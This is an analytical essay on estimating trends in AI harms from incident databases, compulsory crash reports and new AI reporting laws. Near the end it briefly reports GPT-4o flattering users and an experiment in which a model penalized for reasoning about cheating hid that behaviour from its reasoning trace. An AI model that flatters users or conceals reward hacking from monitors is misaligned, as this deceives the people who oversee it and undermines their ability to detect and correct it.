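The most serious attempt to get from incident counts to a real trend is the framework of Mengesha and colleagues. It begins with what they call a monitoring question, which must specify who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, what event counts, and over what period. In their main example, the question is how many conversations per calendar year in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm involve the chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them.

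They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. They use direct measurements if there are any, combine partial sources if there aren't, and failing that ask experts. If even the experts can't agree to within a factor of 100, the rule is to abstain. The two trends together give one of four labels:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
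| Use falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If either trend is flat or unknown, the question is "unclassifiable."

They started with the incident databases to get a minimum. A language model read every AIID record, marked those that matched the question, and gave a low and a high estimate of how many harms each described. For AIM, they downloaded results in batches from a filtered search and checked them by hand.

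| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, matching records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID, estimated number of harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| AIID, records about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AIM, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| AIM, individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Final estimate of harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

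The second row comes almost entirely from two composite reports. One was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was an assessment of chatbot characters, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote harm. As instructed, the model estimated how many people each report covered. Those two records would dominate any chart of "people harmed" that included them.

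Most of AIM's 77 entries were duplicates or composite reports. The three cases from 2025 that remained after cleaning involved four people.

Both cleaned series show a threefold rise, but they contain few records. AIID has only eight, two from 2024 and six from 2025. If the true rate had been the same in both years, a split at least that uneven in favor of 2025 would still occur about one time in seven. AIM's cases can't add much evidence, since they probably include some of the same people. The tool that searched AIID also has a rule to abstain when either period has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless describe the database figures as consistent in direction with their final estimate, which is true but would be true of nearly any increase.

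### Four million conversations

The final estimate doesn't use the databases at all. It goes like this:

1. Take ChatGPT's weekly users for each month, and assume 18% are in the United States.
2. Scale up to all chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of visits to the main AI websites (about 75% early on and 60% later). This gives about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
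3. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all chatbots gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. Based on OpenAI's tests, assume that 60% of the answers were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October on, as better models arrived. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

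Harm per relevant conversation is then 2.4 / 4 = 60% in 2024 and 4 / 12 = 33% in 2025. The 2025 rate is 0.56 times the 2024 rate, a fall of 44%. (The paper writes this ratio as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the fraction should be 1.7/3. The conclusion is unaffected.) Because relevant conversations tripled, harm per conversation fell even though total harm rose, so the label is "mitigating."

The 60% is the failure rate assumed in step 4, and the 33% is the average of the three rates for 2025, weighted toward the months with more users. Apart from that weighting, the number of users, the US share and the 0.15% all cancel out when you divide harm by exposure. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's scoring of its own models.

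That may well be the best evidence anyone outside the companies has. But it means carrying several assumptions over from one company:

- The 0.15% holds for every chatbot, for Americans in particular, and for all of 2024, although OpenAI published it in late 2025.
- Other companies' chatbots failed as often as ChatGPT and improved in the same months. Yet most of the well-known deaths involve teenagers, and companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers, may behave quite differently from ChatGPT.
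- People used the default model, and models didn't get worse over long conversations. OpenAI's older models did.
- The models from before GPT-4o, for which OpenAI gave no figures, failed at the same rate as GPT-4o.
- Ordinary conversations go as well or as badly as the test ones. OpenAI chose "challenging" cases for the test, so 60% is probably too high for everyday use.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and point out that the error from copying OpenAI's figures grows as the company's share of users shrinks. If the other companies' chatbots had kept failing 60% of the time through December 2025, there would have been about 5.3 million harmful conversations that year, and harm per conversation would have fallen to about 43% instead of 33%. Harm per conversation falls under either assumption, but the size of the fall depends on which one is used.

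Yearly totals also hide what happened during 2025. The same inputs imply these weekly numbers:

| | Weekly US chatbot users | Relevant conversations per week | Undesired answers | Harmful conversations per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
| July 2025 | About 165 million | 250,000 | 60% | 150,000 |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |

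If the inputs are right, harmful conversations rose fivefold and then fell by about 80% within months, ending 2025 slightly below their level two years earlier. "Harm is increasing" correctly labels the change between the two yearly totals, but it describes December 2025 badly. The framework can't detect this reversal because it compares only two periods, which Mengesha and colleagues list among its limits.

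### What the 58.6% means

The label comes with weights of 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. To get them, the analyst first guesses how far off each estimate could be, here a factor of two for harm (so 4 million could be anything from 2 to 8 million) and a factor of 1.5 for exposure. A computer then draws many random values from those ranges and checks which label each draw gets.

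A recalculation from the published formulas classifies about 82% of draws as mitigating, 14% as escalating and 4% as too flat to call. The framework then penalizes disagreement about direction by subtracting the 14% from the 82% and treating only the remaining 68% as classifiable. It splits that 68% between mitigating and escalating in their original proportions and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable." The resulting 58.6% for mitigating is therefore lower than the probability that harm per conversation fell, which is over 80% on the study's own assumptions.

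The weights depend heavily on the guessed factors. The weight on mitigating would be about 79% if harm were uncertain by a factor of 1.5, and about 39% if it were uncertain by a factor of three. The method also makes the ratio look less certain than it is, because it draws harm and exposure independently. Both estimates use the same user numbers, so a mistake in those numbers would mostly cancel. Quoting a decimal place implies false precision, but the AI Index and the MIT tracker would do well to state the uncertainty of their trends also.

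The framework looks best where the data are good. US manufacturers and operators of self-driving cars must report crashes, and the count rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Estimated miles rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles, which could be 49% or 68%. Using 49% alone gives 4.4 crashes per million miles and using 68% alone gives 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

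Mengesha and colleagues abstained from judging the trend for three other harms. One was wrongful arrests after false face matches, which stayed flat or increased up to twelvefold between 2022 and 2024, depending on the count used. AIID had six matching records for each year, but the estimated number of people affected rose from six to between 15 and 71. A list kept by the American Civil Liberties Union has two documented cases for each year. The researchers also abstained on deepfake investment scams, because nobody counts the attempts that fail, and on AI-assisted attacks on large financial firms.

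### Does stable bias cancel?

The framework relies on the argument that trends are more trustworthy than totals. Mengesha and colleagues say that stable biases cancel in a comparison over time, as long as the measurement protocol is fixed.

For a single kind of harm, the arithmetic is correct. The trouble starts when you add different harms together. Suppose a database records 10% of deepfake scams and 0.1% of biased automated decisions, and that both percentages stay perfectly stable:

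| | Year 1 harms | Year 1 records | Year 2 harms | Year 2 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake scams | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Biased decisions | 100,000 | 100 | 80,000 | 80 |
| Total | 101,000 | 200 | 82,000 | 280 |

Records go up by 40% while harms go down by 19%. No bias changed. The mix did, and the total gives scams a hundred times more weight per harm than biased decisions. This is a good reason to distrust the AI Index's yearly total even if you believe that reporting has been stable, and a good reason to prefer narrow monitoring questions. (One could object that a scam is worse than a biased decision and deserves more weight. Maybe so, but nobody chose the weight of 100.)

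Mistakes that add records, such as a classifier's false alarms or composite reports, don't cancel out either. Their number doesn't scale with the real harm, so they can dominate a rare category one year and be absent the next, as happened with the two composite reports.

The self-harm case also allows a small test of whether the share of cases recorded is stable. AIID had two records of individual people for an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and six for an estimated 4 million in 2025, or 0.8 records per million and then 1.5. If the estimates are roughly right, the share recorded almost doubled in a year, for one harm in one country. Six records are too few to prove this, but an increase is what you would expect after a year of lawsuits and front-page stories about chatbots and suicide.

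### Was recording stable after 2022?

Probably not, and there are three parts to the question.

Press interest in AI almost certainly grew after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Stanford and AIID's lead editor both name greater awareness as a likely cause of the rise in recorded incidents. The AI Index notes that AIM and AIID both show a sharp increase, with AIM reaching 435 incidents in January 2026. But both databases depend on the news, so a surge of press interest would raise both counts, and their agreement doesn't rule it out as a cause.

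The work of submitting and editing wasn't constant either. Atherton alone accounts for 902 of roughly 1,800 incidents, so the trend depends a lot on how much time one person had. According to the AI Incident Tracker (2025), the latest ID was 1116 on June 23, 2025. It was 1618 at the end of July 2026 and 1828 in mid-November. The pace was therefore roughly 38 new IDs a month in the first period and 60 a month in the second. The increase may reflect a sudden rise in incidents, faster editing, editors going further back in time, or all three.

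Definitions also changed, but mostly in ways that would lower the count. AIID introduced its "issue" and "variant" categories in 2022, which keep some reports out of the total, and its current guide is stricter about harms to society as a whole. These changes can't explain a rise and may hide part of one. The MIT categories were assigned by a tool that, Mylius wrote, called the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so the model doing the coding changed whenever Anthropic released a new version. However, the MIT team has recoded the whole database to keep the years comparable.

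Much of the evidence that could settle this is already public. The AI Incident Database has a calendar of submissions by day and by submitter, a leaderboard of submitters, and a map of which outlets its reports come from. With those, an analyst could redo the yearly count in several ways:

- Count only incidents sent in by people who were active in every year since 2021, or leave out the most prolific submitter.
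- Count only incidents covered by outlets that appear in the database every year.
- Give editors a sample of reports from 2021, without dates, and ask which would qualify under the current guide.

Suppose the second test showed that incidents from the same 30 outlets rose by a third, from 60 in 2023 to 80 in 2025, while the full count rose from 149 to 362. Most of the growth would then have come from outlets the database hadn't drawn on before. The editors may have been reading more widely, or AI harms may have spread to places those 30 outlets don't cover. Kosovo could be an example of either. The 30 outlets may also have hired more AI reporters, so an analyst would need to know how many AI stories of any kind they published each year.

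## Methods for correcting incomplete records, and what compulsory reporting would add

Recounting records by outlet or submitter can show that recording changed, but not how many harms a database missed. Ecologists have a method for estimating what they failed to count, which makes it appealing for incident databases.

### Estimating missed harms from two lists

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples. An ecologist catches some fish from a pond, marks them, puts them back and later takes a second catch. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of the fish in the pond. With incident databases, two lists of incidents replace the two catches.

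Suppose list A has 60 wrongful arrests, list B has 90, and 30 arrests are on both.

1. List A has 30 of the 90 arrests on list B, or one third.
2. If list B is a fair sample of all wrongful arrests, list A has a third of those too.
3. List A has 60 arrests, so there must be about 180 in total.

As a formula:

total = list A × list B ÷ overlap = 60 × 90 ÷ 30 = 180

The two lists contain 120 different arrests between them, so the estimate is that both missed 60.

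Step 2 holds only if the lists are independent, meaning that an arrest on list B is no more likely than any other to be on list A. Two databases that depend on the same newspapers break this condition. Suppose there are 1,000 harms, the press covers 200 of them, and each database records a random half of those 200. Each then has 100 harms, and they share 50. The formula gives 100 × 100 ÷ 50 = 200, which is the number of harms the press covered. The 800 harms it didn't cover don't affect the calculation.

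If harms on list B are r times as likely to be on list A as harms in general, the estimate is the true total divided by r. In the example, database A holds half of the harms in database B but only a tenth of all harms, so r is 5 and the estimate is a fifth of the true total.

Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM draw on substantially overlapping sources, so this problem would affect any estimate made from those two. Kumar and colleagues decline to attempt a similar calculation with the duplicates they merged in their registry. Because their sources overlap and are not random samples, the duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found.

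Errors can also make the estimate too high. If software fails to match 10 of the 30 shared arrests, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises from 180 to 270. Two databases that draw on newspapers in different languages would share few records, which would also inflate the estimate.

The method works much better if one of the lists doesn't come from the news. For example, researchers could survey a random sample of schools about fake nude images of students. If the survey found 40 cases, two of which were in AIID, and AIID had 30 such cases in total, the estimate would be 30 × 40 ÷ 2 = 600. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small (one match would give 1,200, and three would give 400). Surveying more schools, rather than searching more newspapers, would improve it.

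### Adjusting recent months for late reports

Reporting delay is easier to correct, because old copies of a database show how quickly its past totals filled up. Here is an invented database, with the number of incidents known at three points in time:

| Incidents that happened in | Known at the end of that quarter | Known one quarter later | Known two quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 40 | 60 | 72 |
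| April to June | 50 | 75 | |
| July to September | 60 | | |

At the end of September, the latest totals are 72, 75 and 60, which looks like a decline. An analyst can estimate the empty cells as follows:

1. Over their first extra quarter, the totals for the two earlier periods went from 90 (40 + 50) to 135 (60 + 75), a factor of 1.5.
2. Over its second extra quarter, the total for January to March went from 60 to 72, a factor of 1.2.
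3. The April to June total still has the second step to go, so it becomes 75 × 1.2 = 90.
4. The July to September total has both steps to go, so it becomes 60 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 108.

The adjusted series is 72, 90 and 108, a steady rise. Insurers use the same arithmetic, called the chain ladder, to estimate claims that customers have not yet filed.

The correction assumes that editors work at a constant pace. If they hired help in July and entered nearly every incident at once, the count of 60 would already be close to final, and the estimate of 108 would be much too high. An editor who spends a month on the previous year's Balkan news also distorts the correction factors, because incidents found in a one-off search get counted as normal delay. The method also doesn't account for incidents that will never enter the database.

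For the AI Index, the only revision available for an estimate is the rise in the 2023 total from 123 to 149. If the 2025 total grew by the same proportion, it would go from 362 to about 440.

A simpler option is to leave out the most recent months. The tool that Mengesha and colleagues built for searching incident databases excludes the last three by default. Three months is too short for AIID, where more than a third of the records added from May to July 2026 concerned incidents at least four months old.

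### Cheaper disciplines

The following practices do not recover unrecorded harms, but they take little effort and make it possible to distinguish changes in the world from changes in the records.

An analyst should work from a frozen copy of the data and report its date. Agarwal and Nene note that AIID publishes weekly snapshots, which a delay correction also needs, while AIAAIC offers a Google Sheet. AIM is harder to copy in full because it limits downloads to 100 results at a time. Kumar and colleagues also gave every record in their registry a permanent identifier that they never reassign, so a later reader can tell whether a record disappeared or merged with another.

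Codebooks also need dates so that, if an inclusion rule changes in 2026, readers know which rule decided each record. Someone also has to apply the new rule to the old records. Recoding the whole database is slow, but a sample is often enough. If 80 of 100 records sampled from 2021 still qualify under the new rule, analysts should reduce the 2021 total by about a fifth before comparing it with the 2026 total. Correcting for a broader rule is harder, because reports that the old rule rejected may no longer be on file.

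Publishing a result under several codings shows which findings depend on a judgment call. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) did this when comparing the mix of crashes among self-driving cars with the mix among human drivers. The comparison is fair only if both sides leave out minor crashes, and "minor" can be defined in several ways. When the analysis kept any crash in which someone was hurt, an airbag opened or a vehicle was towed, same-direction sideswipes were 2.2 times as large a share of self-driving cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. When it counted a tow only if the other vehicle needed one, the ratio fell to 0.34.

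Companies tow their own cars after light damage if the car can't resume driving itself. In the full data, there were 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Under every definition, driverless cars had a smaller share of crashes that involved no other vehicle and of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path. Jang reports these two findings as results.

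Sometimes too much data is missing to support an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues asked whether AI-assisted attacks were causing more data breaches at large financial firms. Verizon's annual breach reports showed a fall from 117 breaches to 50 at large firms, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. But Verizon didn't know the size of the firm in 648 of the earlier breaches and 892 of the later ones. The true number at large firms could be anywhere from 117 to 765 in the earlier year and from 50 to 942 in the later one, so it could have risen or fallen by hundreds. They classified the trend as unknown, which also shows regulators that they need to ask for firm size.

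### What aviation does with voluntary reports

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Kumar and colleagues point out that, according to NASA, the system's decades of records can't be used to estimate the total frequency of these problems or a stable trend. The number of reports depends on how many people decide to write one, so a campaign encouraging pilots to file reports would raise the number without making flying any more dangerous.

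Aviation also shows that near-complete records are possible for some events. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Bird strikes are an easy case, though, because they often leave marks on aircraft that mechanics inspect regularly, while a biased credit score leaves no physical evidence.

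Wei and Heim also found that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that might fine them. They suggest a separate system for each. An analyst would then have two series with different biases, and adding them together would be a mistake.

### Five years of compulsory crash reports

Reporting is compulsory for companies that make or run self-driving cars in the United States. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, issued a Standing General Order to 108 companies. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human stays attentive.

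FreightWaves' *Questioning new federal crash data requirements* gives the original reporting thresholds. For both kinds of system, companies had to report within a day any crash that involved a death, a hospital-treated injury, a towed vehicle, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist. For automated driving systems, they also had to report monthly all remaining crashes that involved an injury or property damage.

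NHTSA has amended the order three times. The August 2021 amendment made no substantive changes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes the second, in force from May 15, 2023, which gave companies five days to report less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged." NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe the much larger changes made in 2025.

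| In force from | Change | Expected effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Nothing of substance | None |
| May 15, 2023 | Five-day deadline for less serious crashes; new definition of "engaged" | Slower reports; borderline crashes could move either way |
| June 16, 2025 | A tow-away alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable | Fewer driver-assistance crashes |
| June 16, 2025 | Minor damage of $1,000 or less no longer counts if another vehicle hit the self-driving one | Fewer self-driving crashes |
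| June 16, 2025 | Usually only one company reports each crash | Fewer duplicate reports |

The 2025 rule changes all push the count down, but it still rose. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 148 unique crashes of cars and other light vehicles with automated driving systems in 2022, 295 in 2023, 495 in 2024 and 434 in the first half of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues use a total of 1,021 for 2025, which leaves almost 590 for the second half, after the threshold rose. Fleets were growing so fast that the growth hid the effect of the new rules.

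Mengesha and colleagues found that crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, but they did not adjust for the amendment. Their 2024 figure follows the old reporting rules, while their 2025 figure follows the new ones for half the year. If the new rules excluded a quarter of the crashes in the second half of 2025, the 2025 rate under the old rules would be about 6.5.

If the rate did not really fall, the rules must have removed more than half of the crashes, which is unlikely but possible. In Wiacek's data, another vehicle hit or backed into the self-driving one in about 63% of crashes, and nearly nine in ten of those would have to have been minor. The fall is therefore probably real but smaller than it looks.

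The 2025 amendment also ended the requirement that companies with nothing new to report in a given month file a report confirming this. Without that confirmation, which incident databases badly need, a month without a filing can mean that nothing happened, that every crash was below the reporting threshold or that the company failed to report. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies missed.

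### What compulsion fixed, and what it didn't

Compulsory reporting has produced a count that separate teams can reproduce. For July 2021 through June 2025, *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) reduced 2,295 rows to 1,520 incidents, and NHTSA's analysts (Wiacek) counted 1,493, a difference of less than 2%. By comparison, AIM's count of AI incidents is about six times AIID's.

The count still depends on the definition of a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) told NHTSA that it had discarded 25% of the unique records because the event happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no crash. Of the rest, it judged 78% less severe than the crashes human drivers usually report to the police. That leaves about 165 of every 1,000 unique records comparable with police statistics.

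Companies also fill in the form differently. For the type of driver in a driverless car, Waymo enters "None," while its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that counting only "None" gives 456 driverless crashes from 2021 through 2024, of which 455 are Waymo's, while including remote operators gives 576. The narrower count leaves out Cruise's driverless service.

The compulsory crash report form has separate boxes for facts such as injuries and airbags, so researchers can check how often the written account leaves out something that happened. Jang had a language model judge from the narratives alone whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. In 512 crashes the form named a police agency, but in at least 237 of those (46%) the narrative didn't mention the police. At least 20 of 112 narratives left out an airbag that had opened, and 18 of 241 left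 out an injury. News-based databases have no such boxes. If companies leave this much out even when the law requires them to report, coders should not record a "no" just because a news story doesn't mention something.

A company can only report crashes it learns of. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker whose vehicles send back detailed data may report more crashes because it hears about more of them. Owners of ordinary cars with driver assistance may never tell the manufacturer about a crash. The order also doesn't require companies to report mileage. IIHS asked for monthly figures by location, but NHTSA declined, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes monitoring incidents from comparing risks.

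### The new duties to report AI incidents

Laws on AI incidents in general are newer and narrower. The "high-risk" systems in the EU AI Act include those used in hiring, credit and policing, while "systemic risk" covers the most capable general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues summarize who has to report as of May 2026:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Start | Will the public see it? |
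|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | August 2026 in the original Act | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers (not deployers) of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | August 2025 | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | January 2026 | No duty to publish individual reports |
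| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | 2027 | No duty to publish |

A November 2025 proposal by the European Commission complicates the date for Article 73. It would postpone the rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

According to Wei and Heim, China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require companies to report "illegal content" to the government, which is different from reporting harm.

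These laws mainly help with disclosure, when a company that knows about a harm decides whether to tell anyone. A developer that learns of a serious failure can no longer lawfully keep it from the regulator. But the reports go to governments, so journalists, AIID editors and researchers may learn nothing more than before. In the EU, the reports go to different authorities, and no rule requires anyone to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

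Many of the harms in the databases have nobody to report them. When students circulate fake nude images made with an unidentified app, no provider knows about the incident, and scammers who clone voices won't report themselves. Deliberate misuse like this makes up a large part of the existing record, and reporting duties mostly don't cover it. For harms as common as sexual deepfakes, or as private as conversations about suicide, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the platforms.

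The Dutch benefits scandal is a harder case for compulsory reporting. High-risk rules are meant for uses like fraud detection in public benefits, and an agency covered by them would have to report an incident once it recognized one. But the Dutch authorities believed for years that they were catching fraudsters, so they might not have recognized an incident to report.

### Why a new duty breaks the series

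Suppose that 1,000 reportable harms happen every year and a news-based database records 100 of them. Then a reporting law takes effect, regulators publish the reports they receive, and the database records 600 a year. Harm would appear to have risen sixfold, although only the law had changed. The increase would probably take several years, as companies learned what they had to report, which would make it look even more like a real trend.

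A database can avoid this problem by storing the source of each record and continuing to count the news-based records separately. In the example, that series would stay at 100, showing that harm hadn't risen. During the first full year of the law, an analyst could also compare the two series and find that the news captured about a sixth of the reported harms. Multiplying all the earlier totals by six would work only if the news had captured the same share in every earlier year.

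Regulators can keep data more consistent over time by rarely changing definitions. NHTSA's order on crash reports counts a system as involved if it was on within 30 seconds of the crash, and the agency said it kept that window partly because changing it could make trends hard to compare. It stores files from before June 16, 2025 in a separate archive, which marks the break in the data. It now plans to make the order a permanent regulation, and any new thresholds would create another break.

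### What a report should contain

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, covering matters such as the harm, its severity, the people affected and the AI system. If databases and regulators adopted it, combining their records would be much easier than it was for Agarwal and Nene, who found only six fields common to AIID and AIAAIC. But adoption is voluntary, and the other 22 criteria can be left blank. Records that use the framework will still have blanks unless the form requires people to choose between "no" and "unknown."

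Some blanks can't be filled afterward however good the form is, because nobody kept the evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that developers and deployers should keep three kinds of information and give it to investigators on request:

- activity logs, which include the user's prompts, the agent's actions and its written reasoning
- system documentation, such as the instructions a developer gives the model and how it trained the model
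- details of the tools the agent could use, including their permissions and errors

A developer's records can establish a cause that a news story can't. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Someone with only the conversations might have blamed the training data. But even the developer can't always be sure. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each apparently harmless, had combined to cause it.

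Logs can hold private messages and browsing history, so Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep some of this material for investigators and leave it out of the incident report. Even an agent's written reasoning is not a full record of why it acted. In an experiment they cite, training that penalized a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behavior.

Even so, logs would fill some of the emptiest fields in current databases, such as those for an agent's tools and safety controls in Kumar and colleagues' registry. The companies involved may have known the missing facts at the time, but whether anyone can still recover them depends on how long the companies kept the logs.
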